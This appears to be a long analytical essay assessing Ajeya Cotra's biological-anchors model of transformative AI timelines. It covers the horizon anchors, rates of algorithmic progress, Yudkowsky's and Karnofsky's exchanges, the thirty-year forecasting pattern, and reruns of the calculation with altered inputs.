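In his retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that the "seconds" anchor is wrong because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and are moving through tasks that take hours, without being transformative. He also thinks the "years" anchor is unlikely, because few projects really need one person for more than a year. He cites the AI Futures Project's guess that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to start improving itself in earnest.

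Under Cotra's short-horizon anchor, training on signals seconds or minutes apart would be enough to produce transformative AI, however long the resulting model's tasks are. By 2023 GPT-4 could do four-minute programming tasks after training that consisted mostly of predicting words a third of a second apart. The tasks were about 800 times as long as the gap between words. If a model can learn long tasks from mostly short-horizon training, that is evidence for the shortest anchor.

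The short-horizon anchor's median is 10³¹ FLOP in 2020 terms. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, the largest training run of 2025 was equivalent to about a hundredth of that. Its failure to produce TAI can therefore count only against the anchor's lower tail, which is why the anchor's weight fell only from 20% to 16%. Training runs have passed the median only if algorithmic progress has been as fast as the 16-fold-a-year estimate.

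Alexander could defend a weaker version. The task horizons METR measures lengthened faster once developers moved to reinforcement learning, doubling every three and a half months during 2025, compared with about every seven months over 2019 to 2025. If models could do longer tasks because their training included longer attempts, then long-horizon training matters and the gains from next-word prediction were running out. The data also fit this explanation, but compute, algorithms and the tools around the models all improved in the same years, and the measured horizons can't separate the causes.

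When he concludes that all three horizon anchors missed by at least a factor of ten, he also treats each anchor as if it were only its median. Cotra's anchors cover ranges with no gaps between them. A few weeks to a few months falls near the lower end of the long range, where she spread her probability as evenly as anywhere else.

Cotra's March 2026 post bears more directly on the long-horizon anchor. She observed that longer human projects seem easier to divide. Several people can't split the debugging of one failing test, but a month of programming divides into tickets, and projects that take several years of labour nearly always consist of smaller ones. If that holds generally, a system that reliably does 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some copies acting as managers and others carrying out the pieces, and nobody would have to train a model on year-long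 tasks. Cotra had described this chain of short decisions in 2020 as one way to shorten the horizon, and there are now agents that can try it.

She doubts that it will work completely. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that people with no view of the whole could finish it might take two months. Much of the evidence for long tasks also comes from work that is unusually easy to check, such as writing a C compiler or a web browser to a precise specification. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) limits its claim to such work. Hundreds of tests can give feedback throughout, so a month of this work may have an effective horizon of minutes. Models do much worse in Naam's data, which come from messier work where nobody can tell at each step whether things are going well. The idea of an effective horizon would predict that difference,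 but the models' poor knowledge of a company's code and people would also produce it.

The evidence since 2020 favours somewhat shorter horizons than Cotra's weights did, at least for software, and gives no reason to drop the shortest anchor. The evidence is weaker for research judgement, which Cotra still counts among the things AI systems do worse than people.

### What would settle which anchor was closest

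The arrival of a transformative model would not by itself show which horizon length was right, because its training compute would have to be converted into 2020 terms. Suppose somebody trains one in 2028 with 10²⁸ FLOP. If algorithms improved 1.7-fold a year over those eight years, that is equivalent to 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Threefold progress makes it 7 × 10³¹, and 16-fold progress makes it 4 × 10³⁷. The first two are closest to the short-horizon median and the last is closest to the long-horizon one. To choose between these rates, researchers would have to train models with 2020 methods at several sizes and measure how much more compute they need to match newer models on the same tasks. Even then they would be extrapolating, since nobody is going to spend 10³¹ FLOP on obsolete algorithms.

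A laboratory could test the horizon more cheaply by training two copies of a model with the same compute, one on attempts that last minutes and the other on attempts that last days, and comparing them on tasks that take people weeks. If the model trained on short attempts did as well, there would be little reason to use the medium and long anchors for that kind of work. The tasks would have to include some without automatic scoring, because short training may be sufficient only when results are easy to check. Developers could also publish how much of their training compute goes into each phase and how long the attempts are, which would at least replace the guesses in the table above.

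The answer also depends on which model counts as transformative. Cotra's 2022 target is the first model that speeds up AI research manyfold, while her 2020 definition requires the economy to grow tenfold faster. If AI systems do the research between those two events, algorithms may improve by several orders of magnitude, so the same history could support a different anchor under each definition.

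## Did the calculation add anything to its author's judgement?

Most of Cotra's reasons for shortening her forecast in 2022 were new judgements about the target and the horizon, which she could have formed without a spreadsheet. Critics had already suggested that the 2050 date also depended little on the biology.

### Yudkowsky's case against biological estimates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of research on the risks of advanced AI, made the best-known version of this argument in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue between himself, several earlier forecasters and an invented spokesman for Open Philanthropy. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI about as capable as a person at most things.

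He starts with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who in 1988 forecast AGI for about 2010. Moravec used his study of the retina to estimate that a brain performs 10¹³ operations per second. He expected the fastest supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010, and they passed it in the early 2000s. His figure for the brain was only a hundred times lower than Cotra's, yet nobody had built AGI.

In Yudkowsky's view, the date depends on how much computation people can buy, how much they know about building minds, and how much computation a mind needs at each level of knowledge. Moravec could plot only the first of these. To show why that isn't enough, Yudkowsky imagines a law under which the IQ needed to destroy the Earth falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exact, nobody could predict the date of the disaster without knowing the IQ needed today.

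He then compares computation with electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because people know that chips and neurons use energy in completely different ways. They use computation in different ways too, and he thinks comparing their computation sounds more reasonable only because people know so little about how brains compute.

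He also expected biological estimates to be too high. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain must compute in parallel. A chip can perform a billion steps one after another, and it can simulate parallel work far more easily than a parallel machine can simulate a long sequence. Better methods would lower the requirement further.

Cotra could reply that Moravec counted the computation needed to run a brain but not the computation needed to train one. Yudkowsky recalls somebody making this correction around 2006 by estimating the total computation of evolution at about 10⁴³ operations. Yudkowsky found that estimate just as useless as Moravec's, because engineers don't search for designs the way evolution does.

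Cotra's calculation allows for better methods by halving the compute requirement every two to three years. Yudkowsky objected that this treats a new method as a faster version of an old one. Her rate implies that the requirement fell about 50-fold between 2006 and 2021, so a researcher using only 2006 methods should have been able to match any 2021 AI system with about 50 times the compute. Yudkowsky thought this was plainly false.

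Paul Christiano's chess figures, reprinted by Astral Codex Ten, help explain the disagreement. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. But extra compute could not have brought the 1995 program up to the 2015 standard, because old methods stop improving with more compute. The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the level of performance that the researcher holds fixed.

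Karnofsky answered the comparison with electricity in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He would take a forecast based on power consumption seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, if it had reached insect-like abilities at about an insect's level, and if nobody had a better measure. He thinks computation has these properties. Models have kept improving with more computation since then, which supports him but doesn't show that the brain's total is the right amount.

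Yudkowsky's argument about unknowns is very strong against Moravec, who had no estimate of what it takes to train a mind. It is weaker against Cotra, whose constants K and α come from measurements of how much data real networks need, which fill part of that gap for one kind of network. But those measurements don't give the horizon length, and varying it alone can move her median anywhere between 2040 and 2064.

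### The thirty-year pattern

Yudkowsky also cites a law he credits to Charles Platt, that any forecast of strong AI will put it thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 draft fits the law, with a median of 2050. In 1993, the writer Vernor Vinge had also predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Astral Codex Ten points out that other forecasts fit less closely. Moravec's date was 22 years ahead, and so was the inventor Ray Kurzweil's, who predicted 2023 in 2001.

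In his reply, Karnofsky doubted that a line fitted to past forecasts would match the law. Matthew Barnett, who had plotted the forecasts, ran a regression and agreed that the law fitted them poorly. The regression predicted that a forecast made in 2020 would give a date more than thirty years ahead. When he dropped every forecast of a date after 2100, a step he called arbitrary, the law seemed to fit much better, and the median forecast was 25 years ahead.

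Karnofsky also noted that his own median was forty years away, and that other people who read the same report had settled on fifteen years or less. Readers can therefore use the method without arriving at thirty years, and much of the answer depends on their own judgement.

His other answer was that "a few decades" had been a good forecast for the last few decades. In 1988 most people thought AGI was nowhere close, so he considered Moravec's date impressive. If transformative AI arrives around 2030, near the early end of the range that Astral Codex Ten gives for current forecasts, Vinge will have missed by seven years and Cotra by twenty. That would be a good result for the earlier forecasters, but it would not suggest that Cotra's more careful method produces better forecasts.

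### Running the calculation in earlier years

If the thirty-year pattern came from the method itself, the calculation would give a later date each time somebody repeated it. Cotra had discussed a similar point in a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's AI research podcast. She called the method "kind of timeless", because a forecaster in 1950 or 1960 could have made much the same argument about the brain and how much data a large model needs. That forecaster would have centred the requirement where she did, then assumed that better algorithms would cut it by one to three orders of magnitude by 2020.

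With the prices and budgets of the earlier worked example, such a forecast gives a median between about 2040 and 2047, some eighty years after 1960. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known those prices, so the next table uses the hardware that forecasters expected at the time. It sets the requirement at 10³⁵ FLOP in the year of the forecast and halves it every three years, with no limit.

| Year of forecast | Hardware assumed | Median year | Years ahead |
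|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Moravec's: the top supercomputer reaches 10¹³ operations per second in 2010 and speeds up a thousandfold each decade | 2041 | 53 |
| 2001 | Kurzweil's: a $1,000 computer does 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2023 and ten billion times as many in 2049 | 2027 | 26 |
| 2020 | Cotra's | 2049 | 29 |

These are hand estimates. The 1988 row assumes a project has the top supercomputer for a year. The 2001 row assumes each computer runs for three years and budgets follow Cotra's path. Cotra's row comes out two years earlier than the usual 2051 because it counts algorithmic progress from 2020 instead of 2025.

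The medians move from 2041 to 2027 and then to 2049, so the arithmetic can give surprising answers and doesn't by itself produce a forecast of thirty years. Most of the difference comes from the hardware forecasts available at the time. Kurzweil expected a dollar in the 2020s to buy thousands of times more computation than Cotra did.

The test is less reassuring about the weights, because the table gives the 1988 forecaster a requirement that Cotra chose in 2020. A 1988 forecaster who trusted only the lifetime anchor, with its median of 10²⁸ FLOP, would have predicted about 2023, 35 years ahead. A forecaster who thought thirty years was reasonable could have come close to that figure by choosing an anchor.

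David Schneider-Joseph objected that Cotra's penalty for human engineering has no date attached. Alexander wondered in 2026 whether everybody had missed this, but Filan had raised it with Cotra in the interview five years earlier. She said she had compared inventions with nature as they stood in 2020, when cameras, for example, were much closer to eyes than in 1960. She had also made the distribution for the model's size wide enough that ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction would change little. Her distributions are wide enough for ten years of progress at her own rates, which is about a factor of ten, but not at threefold a year, which is a factor of almost 60,000.

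### What free weights allow

Yudkowsky's invented spokesman mentions that Open Philanthropy expects compute costs to halve every two to three years. Yudkowsky replies that he had wondered which "tunable underdetermined parameters" let the model arrive at thirty years so exactly. He was mocking the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, but the remark applies at least as well to the anchor weights.

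In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander showed how easily such parameters produce a chosen date. He imagined a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that ships will too once they are as big as the Moon. The largest ship of 1858 was about 200 metres long. The scientist puts the Moon at about 350,000 metres across, a tenth of its real size, so ships must double in length nearly eleven times. Alexander found a doubling time of 15 years but rounded it up to 18, which moved the answer from 2020 to 2052.

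Cotra had similar freedom. Her calculation also includes a belief about the economy unrelated to biology. She told Filan that she expected AI's effects to build up gradually, with lucrative applications appearing before a transformative model. If she had expected a sudden jump and trusted markets less to spot opportunities, her forecast would have been at least five years earlier and perhaps ten. People who expected AI within five years complained that she was ruling out their view in advance, and she partly agreed.

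However, there is evidence that she didn't adjust the weights to get 2050. She told Filan that she had first weighted all six anchors equally, and that the median was not very different. She had also tried equal weights on the three neural-network anchors alone, with a similar result.

The hand approximation agrees. The table keeps "none of these" at 10%.

| Weights | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2036 | Median year |
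|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 8% | 18% | 2051 |
| Equal on all six anchors | 12% | 22% | 2051 |
| Equal on the three neural networks | 7% | 17% | 2051 |

Cotra's choice of weights therefore did not change the median, which came from the choice of anchors and the trends. The weights did change the forecast for the early years. Cotra told Filan that Open Philanthropy cared most about those years, and that the equal-weight version differed a good deal from hers in that period. Most of that difference comes from her cutting the lifetime anchor's weight to 5%.

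### Karnofsky's claim that the method gives a bound

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), Karnofsky accepts many of the criticisms. He doubts that anyone will create transformative AI with one giant run of trial and error, and he agrees that compute is probably not the only obstacle. He disagrees with an early reader who compared Cotra's model to a climate model, because climate models are meant to include every major factor and hers leaves out some that he thinks will almost certainly matter.

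He uses the calculation to decide which forecasts would be hard to defend. Cotra's trends imply that by 2060 a project could afford about the largest training run anyone could imagine needing, and researchers would have had forty years to solve the other problems. He would be at least mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then. Mild surprise would usually mean he put the probability of arrival by 2060 at 60–65%, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought such a striking claim carried a burden of proof.

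| Date | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathize with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two thirds | One third to 90% |

In his dialogue, Yudkowsky replied that even a soft upper bound requires the imagined training run to work, and he thought it probably wouldn't. He expected a GPT-style network, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained with the methods of the time, to level off not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to GPT was a strong contender. Models have since gone well past GPT-4, but their developers added a great deal of reinforcement learning. Their progress supports Karnofsky's looser claim but doesn't test Yudkowsky's prediction about the exact method.

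Cotra put 10% on "none of these", which is her estimate of the probability that Yudkowsky was right about such runs. The next table raises that share and changes the growth rates. It uses the hand approximation and, except in the last row, her limits on algorithmic gains.

| Inputs | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 18% | 63% | 76% |
| "None of these" at 25% | 15% | 52% | 63% |
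| "None of these" at 50% | 10% | 35% | 42% |
| Chip prices stop falling around 2038 | 18% | 41% | 46% |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year, with no limit | 49% | 90% | 90% |

Karnofsky's lower limits hold until the probability given to "none of these" reaches about 50%, and Cotra didn't see how anyone could defend a figure that high. They also hold if progress in chip prices ends early. They would fail for someone who is confident that no amount of compute would be enough, but that person rejects the assumption behind the whole calculation, which is that some amount would be. Cotra told Filan that anyone who gives that assumption a 10% chance can't get more than a 10% chance of transformative AI this century from her model.

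His upper limits do worse. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the 2036 figure rises to the top of his range and the 2060 figure goes well past it. But he didn't get those limits from the calculation. He objected to more than 75% by 2060 because transformative AI didn't feel around the corner and it is hard to be confident about something forty years away. Cotra's date can still serve as an upper bound, because the error in the growth rates made it too late, but a bound that is fifteen years too late is much less useful.

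The interview with Filan also shows that Cotra's own spreadsheet lowers the 10% to 3% by 2100, as the tournament copy does. When she held it at 10% during the interview, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 fell from about 80% to 70%, so her published 78% seems to include the drop to 3%.

The calculation supports 2050 as a date by which the brute-force route has an even chance of being affordable. Treating 2050 as the median date for transformative AI relied on Cotra's judgement that the factors missing from the calculation roughly cancel out. In a passage that Karnofsky's reply quotes, she weighs the chance of a cheaper route against distortions in the other direction and reads the result as a "rough central estimate". She admits to reaching this view by mentally combining many considerations.

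### What Cotra believed before and after

Open Philanthropy already had a view before Cotra started. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. Cotra told Filan that the foundation had been acting on this as an interim bet and wanted to know whether there was a good case for it. Her report put the chance by 2036, the end of those twenty years, at 18%.

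The calculation was a check on the foundation's strategy, even though it ended up supporting that strategy. If she had found no plausible way to get transformative AI within thirty years, she thought the foundation would have moved towards work that takes a generation to produce results, such as programmes for high-school students. It would also have had less reason to talk to current machine-learning researchers, since the people who eventually built the technology might be those researchers' children's age.

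When Filan asked whether the report had helped her choose research projects to fund, Cotra said that the valuable parts were the intuitions she had absorbed about machine learning, her understanding of how models scale, and the researchers she had met. She couldn't trace specific ideas back to the probabilities. She doesn't give her median from before the project, so the interview doesn't show how many years the work moved her forecast. The clearest recorded change is that she went from favouring long horizons to being very uncertain about horizon length.

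The work also gave her an argument for her existing view that AGI forecasts should be more spread out. She had noticed that people tended to fall into two camps. Some thought AGI could arrive any day because a computer as powerful as the brain was now cheap, while others thought deep learning would never produce it and put it perhaps seventy years away. The cost of training supported her view, because AGI could cost far more than one computer as powerful as the brain and still become affordable within a few decades.

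### Forecasts made without the model

Several forecasts that used no biological anchors gave similar dates. In a survey of 352 AI experts by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median answer for AI that outperforms humans at all tasks was 2062, according to Astral Codex Ten. Cotra described the survey as broadly in line with her own curve, with an even chance by 2050 or 2060 and 70–80% by the end of the century. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median in early 2022 was 2052.

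The Metaculus forecasters could have read Cotra's report, so only the survey is clearly independent of it. The survey is also an unreliable standard, because small changes in question wording changed the answers a lot. It asked when AI would beat people at everything, which transformative AI doesn't have to do. One would therefore expect transformative AI to arrive earlier, and a gap of ten years is unremarkable.

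Alexander offered two explanations for why the forecasts agreed. They may all be right, just as hundreds of proofs of the Pythagorean theorem reach the same result because it is true. Or the forecasters may all be adjusting their numbers towards a date that sounds sensible. The average of the Metaculus, survey and Cotra forecasts was roughly what he already believed, so he barely changed his mind.

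The agreement is less informative than it looks because of how Cotra worked. She told Filan that she used two other methods, a forecast from very general assumptions and an extrapolation of economic history, as sanity checks, and would have worried if they had diverged greatly from her result. This is sensible, but it means she would have looked for mistakes if the result had been far from the usual range, and not if it had been near 2050. A commenter on Karnofsky's reply complained that the report takes in a lot of assumptions and returns less than it started with. This is fair if only the median counts as output.

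### What the structure supplied

People who forecast AI without a model like Cotra's often judge by how impressive its progress looks. She told Filan that this approach gives wildly different answers depending on the scale used to measure progress. Someone who thinks AI has automated 0.1% of jobs might expect the rest to take a thousand years, while someone who thinks it has solved vision, hearing and language might expect to put the pieces together in a couple of years. Computation gave her a scale that was at least partly measurable, with a stated rule for turning any amount of it into a date. By her account, this left her with a range of about 10 to 80 years instead of 1 to 1,000.

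The biological totals also gave Cotra limits that don't depend on the weights. The computation of one human lifetime is a rough lower limit, and she could explain why training would probably take far more. Evolution's total is a rough upper limit, and her trends bring it almost within reach by 2100. Someone who thinks AGI will take centuries therefore has to say which trend will fail, or why so much computation would not be enough. Karnofsky thought the report weakened several biological arguments for short timelines but offered nothing to change the mind of someone who expected AI soon for other reasons.

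Readers could also change any input and rerun the model. Marius Hobbhahn got 2036 this way, and nostalgebraist tested how much the forecast depended on chip prices. In the comments on *Draft report on AI timelines*, the reader who liked the climate comparison argued that people should work out their own date from Cotra's model, adding whatever they think it lacks, instead of averaging her date with other forecasts.

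Alexander's rerun of the forecast in Astral Codex Ten shows both the value and a danger of changing its inputs. He dropped the genome anchor and put 20% on each of the others. He cut the spending ceiling to 0.1% of GDP and economic growth to 2%, and assumed that the price of compute would halve every 3.5 years. He also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every 1.5 years, about twice as fast as in Cotra's forecast. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do much.

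In the hand approximation, his inputs give about 2063, or about 2064 with Cotra's slower algorithmic progress. Doubling the speed of that progress made almost no difference because he kept her limits on the total gains, and the faster progress soon reached them. Without those limits, his inputs give about 2048. The input that later proved most important was already in the spreadsheet, but a reader who changed only the rate would have concluded that it hardly mattered.
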